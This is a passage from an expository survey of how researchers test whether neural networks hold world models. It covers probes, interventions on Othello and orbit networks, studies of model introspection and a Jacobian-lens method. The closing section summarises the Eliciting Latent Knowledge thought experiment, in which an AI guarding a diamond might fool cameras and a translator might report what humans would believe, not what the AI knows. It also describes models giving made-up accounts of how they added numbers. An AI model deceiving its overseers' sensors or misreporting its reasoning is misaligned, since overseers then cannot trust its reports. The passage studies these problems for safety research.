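Fine-tuning also changes the network's weights, so it can damage what it is meant to reveal. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeats the orbit experiment and argues that this happened there, while *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the missing law to how the network received its data. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning, so a single pair can't be a fixed property of the original network. With 10 labelled examples, the Othello transformer scored 0.862 for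 respecting state and 0.363 for distinguishing it. With 500, it scored 0.578 and 0.853.

The objection doesn't affect the taxi experiments, where nobody changed the networks after training, and it doesn't apply in the same form to the language models, whose weights stayed fixed while they processed the examples. It also doesn't show that every network that fails holds a model. A held model is one that the system can use, and a network that can use its knowledge of the board for nothing except predicting moves holds that knowledge only in a narrow sense. The Othello transformer could also use it to count discs, so the claim that it has no model of the board seems too strong.

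### Later tests of larger models

The compression and distinction measures need deterministic rules and a complete list of states, which Vafa and colleagues named as their main limitation. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) extends the underlying idea to worlds with hidden facts and random events. It treats two histories as the same if every agent with a limited memory, acting for a limited number of steps, would face the same probabilities of what it observes next. Two histories can therefore share a state for a simple agent but not for a more capable one.

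Most tests of large language models avoid the problem of unknown states by using artificial worlds, where software keeps track of the true state. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) describes 43 small grid worlds, each with tasks in predicting hidden parts of a sequence, noticing that something has changed, and planning. The 517 human participants did better than five leading reasoning models in every world and on every kind of task. They also used a larger share of their actions to reset the world to its start, which makes it possible to try one change at a time. The comparison dates from October 2025 and does not cover models released since.

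Language models do better when they are trained on the world they are tested on. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained them to predict the result of each action in five text-based environments, including a simulated shop and simple science experiments. With enough training, the models learned consistent rules, and agents that used their predictions to check actions in advance made better choices. GPT-4o improved by 5.5% in the shop. The benefits depended on the complexity of the environment and the range of behaviour in the training data. The effect of range agrees with the Manhattan and Othello results, where networks trained on random routes and random games coped best with detours.

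There are several ways to check such a prediction. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compares predicted responses with records of what real software did in seven areas, and draws its test tasks and training data from different sources so that memorised answers won't help. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) also checks whether an agent acts the same way in the predicted world as in the real one. The two standards can disagree, because a predicted shop page with only the price wrong is almost correct as text but could change what the agent buys. Predictions can also start well and get worse as errors build up. In *World Agent* (2026), where language models have to keep a simulated world running, a run counts as derailed if its completion score reaches 0.5 in the first round and later drops below 0.2.

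Size doesn't always limit a model's performance. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that fairly small language models keep track of the people and things in natural stories better than human readers. In the grid worlds, people beat much larger models, but those models had to discover unfamiliar rules by acting, whereas stories mostly follow rules that readers and models have already learned.

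*CivWorldBench* (October 2026) tests three abilities separately. Eleven leading language models read text histories from a simulated world with many agents, then had to forecast what would happen, infer facts that the histories didn't reveal, and predict the effect of a deliberate change. For the last task, the software can run the same world with and without the change, which is impossible with real events. The models still needed to improve at inferring hidden facts, predicting intermediate states and judging the size of effects. Their overall scores correlated more closely with rankings of real-world forecasting ability than with an index of general capability. This is some evidence that the benchmark measures knowledge that applies to real events, though a model could also do well at both the benchmark and real-world forecasting by being generally careful with probabilities.

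## Measuring and altering internal states

Behavioural tests use only a network's outputs, so they couldn't settle whether the Othello transformer keeps track of the board internally. Researchers can also record every activation inside the network for any input, and they can change some activations and let the network continue calculating. Neuroscientists can do both in a living brain, but only for a small fraction of its cells.

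### Training a probe

A *probe* is a simple predictor that researchers train to estimate a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Suppose a network trained on the walker's moves computes 100 activations after each move. A researcher runs it on several thousand histories and records the activations and the walker's current square for each one. The researcher then keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the probe's weights on most of these examples so that it predicts the correct square as often as possible. The probe's score is its accuracy on the remaining examples.

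A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. To choose among five squares, it computes five sums, one for each square, and picks the largest. To estimate a number, such as a distance, it computes only one sum. Its score is then usually R². If the 100 activations are the coordinates of a point in a space with 100 dimensions, each sum measures how far the point lies in one direction. A *nonlinear probe* is a small neural network, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways.

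A high score shows that the activations contain enough information for the probe to compute the square, but not that the network computed it. The walker's square depends only on the number of right moves minus the number of left moves, so even a linear probe could compute it if the network had only copied the moves into its activations.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe's own learning. They trained probes on representations from ELMo, a language network, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then created a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Dog" might always be an adverb, for example. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only succeed by recognising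 each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe could learn nearly any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 hardly reduced its accuracy on the real task but made memorising labels much harder. The linear probe tagged parts of speech about as accurately as the other two and was the most selective.

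Accuracy and selectivity can also rank a network's layers differently. A linear part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, and a probe that identifies a word can often predict its part of speech without using the context. The same probe was 96.3% accurate on a version of the network whose context-reading layers had never been trained.

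*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of control tasks. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation and the task isn't much like language. This is a fair objection to treating selectivity as a precise measure. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the answers. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes another score, based on how briefly one can specify the labels to someone who already has the activations. Researchers still use control tasks. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes one for parts of speech.

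### Information that a network barely uses

A control task can't show whether a network uses what a probe finds. The walker network's activations might record how many moves have gone by, and a probe could read that number even if no prediction depended on it. To find out, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they deliberately change the internal state and check whether the predictions change as expected.

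In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) measured and altered internal states in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", which should end with "Anna". He split the activations into many components and found some that were far more active when one particular name was the answer. The model's odds of preferring the right name to the wrong one averaged about 42 to 1, and removing one such component roughly halved them. But when he removed fifteen of them together, the model still chose the right name in 98% of sentences.

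The components contributed to the answer, but the model had other ways to reach it. The components that singled out a name most sharply tended to have less effect on the output. These results come from a preprint on one small model and one kind of sentence, so they don't show how common this is. They do show that "the network uses this information" can mean that the information has some effect on the answer, is enough to change it, or is something the answer depends on entirely.

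### Criteria for a learned world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, turned these concerns into a set of tests. They start from a simplified description of the world, such as the positions of the discs on an Othello board. The network contains a model of it if a simple function, usually a linear probe, can compute this description from the activations. Three further conditions rule out trivial cases and test whether the model matters:

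- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function can compute the same description from the network's input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can compute it from the network's output.
- It is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it, so that a researcher who alters it can predict how that aspect will change.

They also allow a model to be *local*, meaning that it works only for some inputs. They suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

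A network that tracks the walker perfectly would fail the first condition, because a simple sum of the moves gives the square. This seems harsh if the network uses the square in its predictions, but the condition stops researchers from crediting a network with information that was already easy to get from the data. For example, researchers have found linear maps of the world's geography in the activations of language models. But counts of which words appear near each other already contain rough information about geography, so finding the map with a probe doesn't by itself show that the model learned it.

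The walker network would pass the second condition. Squares 2, 3 and 4 permit the same moves, so nobody could recover the square from a list of legal moves. Testing the third condition would require an experiment.

These tests use a weaker definition of a world model than a set of states with a transition function. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require only that the network represent the present state, and they leave the effects of actions for later work. They also don't assume that a perfectly accurate network must have a world model.

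### The board inside the Othello network

Othello is a better test case than the walker because adding up the moves doesn't give the full board position. A sum can show which squares are empty, since discs never leave the board, but a disc's colour depends on every later move that turned it over.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) gave a network only lists of Othello moves, with an arbitrary symbol for each of the 60 squares where players can move. The network had eight layers, each with 512 activations per move. After the network trained on 20 million random legal games, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy only on games that didn't begin with it. That copy's top-ranked move was illegal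 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47%, while reading the board from an untrained network gives 25.4%. Even an untrained network therefore seems to contain a good deal of information about the board, because random weights still preserve some record of the moves. The evidence for a learned board is the drop from 25.4% to 1.7% after training. The board was harder to read from the network trained on championship games, which also did much worse in the behavioural tests.

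Next the researchers edited the network's internal representation of the board. To make the network treat a white disc on E6 as black, for example, they changed the activations in small steps, each time in the direction that most increased the probe's score for "black" on E6. Editing one layer wasn't enough, because later layers still received information about the original board and could undo the change. So they repeated the edit in each layer from the fourth onwards and then let the network make its predictions.

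The researchers scored each edit by comparing the network's top N moves with the N moves that would be legal on the edited board, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. Across 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edits and 2.68 without them. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59, so the network can't have been relying on memories of similar positions.

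The edits changed the network's predictions to fit the new board, so the network must have been using something very close to what the probe was reading. A flexible probe might find edits that change its own output without changing anything the network uses, but that can't explain these results, because the probe never received any information about which moves were legal.

Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares mattered to a given prediction. For the network trained on random games, these were almost always just the squares that made the move legal. For the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play.

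### "Mine" and "yours"

Linear probes made errors on at least 20% of squares, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network's code for the board was nonlinear. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a simple linear code in the same network (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). It recorded each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

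Some arithmetic shows why this mattered so much. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = m × t.

A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, so it can't get the colour from them. It can still identify empty squares. If 53% of squares are empty and the probe is right on half of the rest, its accuracy will be about 53 + 47/2 = 76%. The linear probes for black and white reached 75%, while those for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6%, slightly more than the nonlinear probes for black and white.

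The new code also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations in each layer, which pushed them in the "mine" direction. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 with no edit. They also made the network treat an occupied square as empty, with 0.02 errors. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, repeated the linear edits with near-perfect results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. A method that needs no labelled examples matched these features to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

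The 2022 experiments had correctly shown that the network represented the board, but the researchers had looked for it in human terms. Nanda and colleagues describe this as a danger of projecting preconceptions onto a network. They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron for the square of the distance between two bodies. A researcher looking for the distance would call the representation nonlinear, while one looking for the squared distance, which appears in Newton's law, would call it linear. So whether a state is explicit in a network's activations depends partly on what the researcher is looking for.

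### Many local rules

A simple program could keep an Othello board up to date by applying the short published rule for turning over discs after each move. The Othello network can't do this. Each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so when the network processes a new move, its first layers can't start from the finished board that its last layers computed for the previous move. It has to reconstruct the board from the whole list of moves within its eight layers, even though a game can last 60 moves.

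In 2024, researchers who traced what individual neurons do found that the network seems to do this with many rules, each for a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 count as that player's. The neuron involved doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The rule can be wrong, because the move may not flip the discs on B4 and C4, and later layers then have to correct the result.

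The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. For about three-quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal, the researchers found a neuron that recognised the pattern, or a group of patterns including it, almost without error. Disabling one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the move by only about 1.5% on average, so the network has several ways to reach the same answer. The researchers' best guess was that the whole network is a collection of such rules, but they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a more concise method.

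The network may not always need the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal board in the second half of the game changed the predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 for no edit. The network therefore seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

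*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes explanations that match only a network's outputs from those that also match the steps the network takes to produce them. The published rules of Othello describe the network's outputs extremely well, but they don't describe its steps, which seem to involve hundreds of local rules and corrections.

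The network still seems to have a world model, although some people take the local rules as evidence that it doesn't. A world model doesn't have to be concise. A transition function can be a table, and the edits show that the network has a usable representation of the board, even if it computes it clumsily. But a collection of local rules is likely to have gaps that a general rule wouldn't, and it may leave traces of the order of the moves in the activations, as the behavioural tests suggested.

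The Othello edits are evidence that the network represents the present board. They don't show that it represents boards that could follow, which it doesn't need to do just to predict the next move. There is better evidence of this for a chess network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela Chess Zero represents the best moves later in a line of play as well as the next one, and that in certain positions its choice depends heavily on those later moves. Unlike the Othello network, Leela receives the board as input and learned to choose strong moves.

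### Place cells and grid cells

Neuroscientists were reading maps from brains long before researchers trained a neural network on Othello. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat's hippocampus, now called *place cells*, that fired mainly when the animal was in a particular place. In 2005, Torkel Hafting and colleagues described *grid cells* in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor.

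A single place cell gives little information about a rat's position when the rat is outside the area where that cell fires, but many cells together can cover a whole room. In 1993, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded dozens of place cells at once and calculated a rat's position from their activity. This is much like using a probe, and it has the same weakness. The recorded cells' activity is related to the rat's position, but the rat might use other cells to find its way.

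Two later experiments tested this by changing brain activity. In 2015, Gaetan de Lavilléon and colleagues identified a place cell in a mouse and stimulated a part of the brain involved in reward every time the cell fired during sleep. When the mouse woke up, it headed for the place where that cell normally fired. The mouse hadn't received any reward there while awake, so the link between the cell and the place must have influenced where it went.

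In 2020, Nick Robinson and colleagues activated place cells directly in mice. The mice ran along a virtual track and licked a spout for a reward at one location. The experimenters used light to record which cells were active at which locations, and then to switch on a few of the cells for the rewarded location while the mice were elsewhere on the track. The mice tended to lick as if they had reached the reward. This resembles the Othello edits, since the experimenters changed the animal's internal representation of its position and its behaviour changed to match.

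The Othello evidence is more precise in some ways. Researchers can restart the network from the same state and compare thousands of edits with a published list of legal moves. In the mice, the experimenters could predict only that a certain behaviour would become more likely. But some evidence suggests that brains use their maps to represent more than the present. In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found that before a rat set off towards a remembered goal, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path to it. This is the kind of trial run that Craik proposed, though recording the sequence can't establish that the rat used it to choose its path.

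### Force and ellipse in the orbit networks

Vafa and colleagues found no sign of Newton's law when they adapted their orbit network to predict forces. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues examined that network's internal numbers and found a problem at the point where it receives a planet's position.

The network receives each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins along an axis that runs from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the Earth's distance from the Sun), and it stores a separate list of 768 numbers for each bin. The lists are random at the start of training, so neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the axis. If training had put the lists in order, a linear probe could have recovered the coordinate from them, but the best probe had an R² of only about 0.86. With bins spread evenly along the axis, this means a typical error of about 11 AU, which is more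 than Saturn's distance from the Sun.

Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map can't compute distances reliably, and so can't compute a force that depends on them. In their small-scale trials, the map improved with more data and fewer bins. According to the formula they fitted to these trials, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

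The poor map may not be the whole explanation. The network predicted positions far more accurately than it would have by repeating a planet's last position, so it must distinguish nearby positions. It could store the map nonlinearly, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, or build a better map in later layers.

They then trained new networks on a simpler problem, with one planet moving around a sun of fixed mass. These networks received the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so they didn't have to learn a map. At first, small errors built up over successive predictions, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this. The researchers also varied how many past positions a network could use, and trained linear probes to find either the force on the planet or the shape and orientation of its elliptical orbit.

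| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse | Error in long predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | larger |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | smaller |

The network with two positions seems to use something like Newton's method, calculating a force and then the next position. The one with a hundred seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler could have done. It predicts better because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise, whereas two noisy points give only a rough estimate of the planet's velocity. So the more accurate network has the less general model, and someone looking for the law of gravity would have chosen the wrong network if they had judged by prediction.

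The result for force is less surprising than it looks, though. If r₀ is the planet's previous position, r₁ its present one and r₂ the next, and the time Δt between them is short, then

r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that predicts r₂ accurately from r₀ and r₁ has to produce something close to a, and for a planet of fixed mass this is the force apart from a constant factor. A probe could therefore find the force just by combining the network's input and output. This can't account for everything, because on the tightest and most elongated orbits the planet swings past the sun within about one time step, and the approximation fails. But it means that the task itself pushes the network towards the force when only two positions are available. The R² of about 0.9 in the other column is also hard to interpret without knowing what the same probe would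 find in an untrained network.

Liu and colleagues point out a more general limitation of probing, which is that researchers must know in advance what to look for. They looked for force and ellipses because Newton and Kepler had already published their laws. If a network used some unfamiliar quantity, the probes would miss it, just as the probes for black and white missed the linear code for "mine" and "yours". Even a perfect probe leaves the knowledge implicit, because the network never writes out an equation. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a system that searches the activations for simple relationships. Another approach is to train a *verbaliser*, a language model that describes activations in words.

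The two orbit studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could transfer what it had learned to a new task, while Liu and colleagues tested what a linear probe could find inside one. The networks also received different inputs. Neither study found a precise representation of force when the network had a long history to use, and Liu and colleagues explain this well by noting that an ellipse gives better predictions. They found a precise representation only after they prevented the network from using older positions.

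That restriction wouldn't solve the original problem, where the sun's mass could vary. Two positions show roughly how fast a planet is moving but not how quickly its velocity is changing, so a network would need at least a third position to work out how strongly an unknown sun pulls on the planet. It would also have to combine the masses and distances of several bodies.

The probes show that the force can be read from the two-position network's activations, but not that the network's predictions depend on it. An edit like those in the Othello experiments could test this. If researchers shifted the activations in the direction that corresponds to a stronger pull towards the sun, the predicted position should move towards the sun by the amount Newton's second law gives. They could also fine-tune the same network to predict forces in new systems, as Vafa and colleagues did with theirs. If the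 network passed the first test but failed the second, it would be using the force for its original task but unable to apply it to the new one.

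## Asking a system what it knows, and translating its activations into words

A probe can find only a quantity that a researcher has already thought of. With a language model, a researcher can also ask what it knows or how it reached an answer. The reply may be false even without any intent to deceive, just as people who chose between identical stockings gave sincere but false reasons for their choice. But researchers can compare a language model's reply with its activations.

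### How a model adds, and how it explains adding

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 without writing down any steps. The model uses two paths at once. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

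When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply gave the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method is correct, but neither of the model's two paths works that way. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and its training text contained no description of the two paths for it to imitate.

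The tracing is also imperfect, since the researchers followed the calculation in a simplified substitute for the network and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The example also covers only an explanation given after the answer. A model that writes out the carrying first may well use it, because each digit it writes becomes part of its input.

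### Stating a rule that no example states

Models do better when asked what they have learned than when asked how they calculate. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples that each gave a small piece of information about a hidden fact, then asked the models for the fact.

In one task, every example gave the distance between a known city and a place with a label such as "City 50337". No example said that the place was Paris, but three distances are usually enough to locate a point on a map, so the examples together contained the answer. The fine-tuned model could identify the place as Paris and answer further questions about it. In another task, the model learned from single coin flips and then had to say whether the coin was biased. In a third, it saw only pairs of inputs and outputs from an unnamed function, and could sometimes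 write the function's definition or calculate its inverse.

The models answered without examples in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning, so they must have combined the evidence during training. They did better than models that received the examples in the prompt instead. But the ability was unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complicated rules, and success varied widely between tasks. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

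The equivalent for the walker would be to train a language model only on lists of legal moves and then ask it how many squares there are. A right answer would be good evidence that the model held the row of squares, but a wrong answer would be weak evidence against it, because the model might be able to use the row but not describe it.

Later studies asked models about their own habits. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices that were never described with words like "risky", and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a related experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give random weights to different features in a decision. The models reported the weights accurately, though they couldn't have guessed them from common sense.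 Plunkett and colleagues noted that the models may have stored a fact about themselves during training rather than observed their decisions as they made them.

### Finding the words a model is ready to use

These experiments show that some of what a model holds can reach its answers, but they do not show which internal states the answers come from. Gurnee and colleagues looked for those states directly, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026).

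Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, starts from a small change to the activations at one layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the activations at the last layer, both for the present word and for later ones. A table of numbers called a Jacobian gives the size of each of these effects. The researchers calculated such tables at many positions in a thousand passages of text and averaged them to get one table, J, for each layer. The model already has its own table, W, for turning its last activations into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Leaving out a step that rescales the numbers, the lens gives

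scores = W J h,

where h is the list of activations at the chosen layer. The highest scores belong to the words that these activations generally make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

The averaging matters because results from a single passage can be misleading. For example, activations that represent a spider make the model more likely to output "8" in a question about legs, but not in most other passages. Averaging largely removes this effect and keeps the tendency to output "spider".

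Each word therefore has its own pattern of activations, and the researchers could swap one word's pattern for another's. They gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how strongly the patterns for "spider" and "ant" were present and exchanged the two amounts, leaving everything else alone. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated step like this one, swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

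The lens selects patterns by their effect on words, so, as expected, they influence what the model reports. To test whether other activations could have the same effect, the researchers built a fuller representation of each concept without using the lens. They divided it into a part made of lens patterns and a remainder, and swapped each part separately. They ran one experiment in which the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, and another in which it had to answer two-step questions.

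| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five words | Answer to a two-step question changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| The lens pattern for the word | 88% | 60% |
| The part made of lens patterns | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens patterns held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part made of lens patterns accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the first experiment's representations and roughly 10–15% in the second's, but produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the rest influenced answers mainly by changing the lens patterns in later layers.

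The "spider" pattern might contain a little of "8", in which case swapping in "ant" would also insert some of the answer. To check this, the researchers swapped the answers' patterns as well. Swaps of the unstated step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8".

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how a single swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. All four calculations therefore seem to use one shared representation. In the full set of 192 trials, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, swaps produced the right new answer 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may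 handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens patterns for number words may not match the patterns the model uses.

### What stays outside the words

Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the set of activations that a few lens patterns can combine to form. About 25 patterns are typically active at once, and they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. Much of what the model does doesn't seem to depend on these patterns.

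The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted in the text. The results were similar for all eight passages they tried.

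In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of about equal length. It broke its own lines in the right place, so it must have been keeping track of their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where it broke lines. So the model can use a quantity without having it ready to report, but asking about the quantity can make it available.

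A wider test removed the ten strongest lens patterns at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero when the researchers removed patterns from the widest range of layers. It did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced the ones it would otherwise have held internally.

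The two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used for addition may be among the processes that stay outside. In a test on Claude Opus 4.5, the lens showed the result of each step in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in order (21, 42, 49), but not how the model added 4 and 17. A model could therefore report its intermediate results truthfully and still make up its explanation of how it got them.

The lens also can't directly show an idea that takes several tokens, because it has patterns only for single tokens. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise, which could mean either that those layers contain nothing the model could report or that the lens can't read them. So failing to find knowledge with the lens is not good evidence that the model lacks it.

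The "workspace" in the paper's title comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop a version of the theory based on networks of nerve cells. That version predicts "ignition", in which the brain suddenly settles on one interpretation of an unclear input. Gurnee and colleagues tested for something similar by giving the model blends of two country names. In early layers the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model they switched sharply to one country or the other.

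The similarity is real, but networks can make sharp choices for many reasons. The brain's workspace also depends on signals traveling back and forth between regions, while a transformer passes each word through its layers once, in order. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this difference and take no position on whether the model has experiences.

### Whether such reports are introspection

Singh and colleagues had published their case against claims of introspection in language models two months earlier. For a report to count as introspection, they required that it depend on the model's internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, and that it come from a representation *about* those states, not just from the states themselves. A model also uses its internal states to judge whether a film review is favourable, but nobody would call that introspection.

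They applied the first condition to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who sorted sentences into two groups by a pattern in a model's activations, showed the model examples with their group labels, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, as if it could observe its own activations. But Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do as well or better using only the numbers that represent each word before the network processes it. When they replaced the pattern with an arbitrary one unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always chosen the more common label.

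Singh and colleagues also re-examined a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, in which Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had inserted a concept into their activations. The trials were either normal or altered, so a model could have succeeded just by detecting that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt was strange, with an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X". Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced the original result, but they also often classified the strange prompts as altered activations. Even when "altered prompt" was a separate answer, they couldn't reliably distinguish altered prompts from altered activations.

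Singh and colleagues argue that passing these tests doesn't show that a model can introspect, because a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large could also pass. They don't claim that models are incapable of introspection, and they couldn't test the Claude model that Lindsey had used.

The Jacobian lens experiments satisfy the first condition, because the researchers changed the activations directly and the reports changed to match, but they don't satisfy the second. In one experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in it, began its reply with a claim to have noticed one, and let it name the thought. When they inserted the pattern for "lightning", it named lightning. When they inserted nothing, it was most likely to name an elephant, which the lens had also found in the activations while the model read the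 prompt. The elephant report matched an internal state, but it was false because no thought had been planted.

The second condition matters less for finding out what a system knows. A thermometer has no representation of its own mercury, but its reading is useful because the temperature causes it. The swaps are evidence of a similar causal connection between some of the concepts a model uses and what it reports. No comparable evidence supports a model's account of where a concept came from or how the model used it, and the addition example is evidence against trusting such accounts.

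### The diamond in the vault

Researchers could train another system to translate a model's activations instead of relying on the model's own answers. In December 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described a basic difficulty with this idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. It has learned to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. To predict well, it presumably keeps track of where the diamond is. The owners can't read its activations, so they train a translator to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where people already know the answer.

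The translator could learn to report what the AI's activations represent, or it could learn to work out what a person would believe after watching the camera footage and report that instead.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Translator that reports the AI's knowledge | Translator that predicts human belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | Safe | Safe |
| A thief took the diamond | An empty stand | Gone | Gone |
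| A thief took it and put a photograph in front of the camera | A diamond | Gone | Safe |

If the training includes only the first two rows, both translators get a perfect score. Adding more cases like the third doesn't help if people label them from the camera, because they will label the photograph "safe" and training will penalise the honest translator. The owners could set up some thefts themselves and label those correctly. But an AI might eventually find ways to fool the cameras that nobody had thought of or could recognise, and the translators might give different answers only in those cases.

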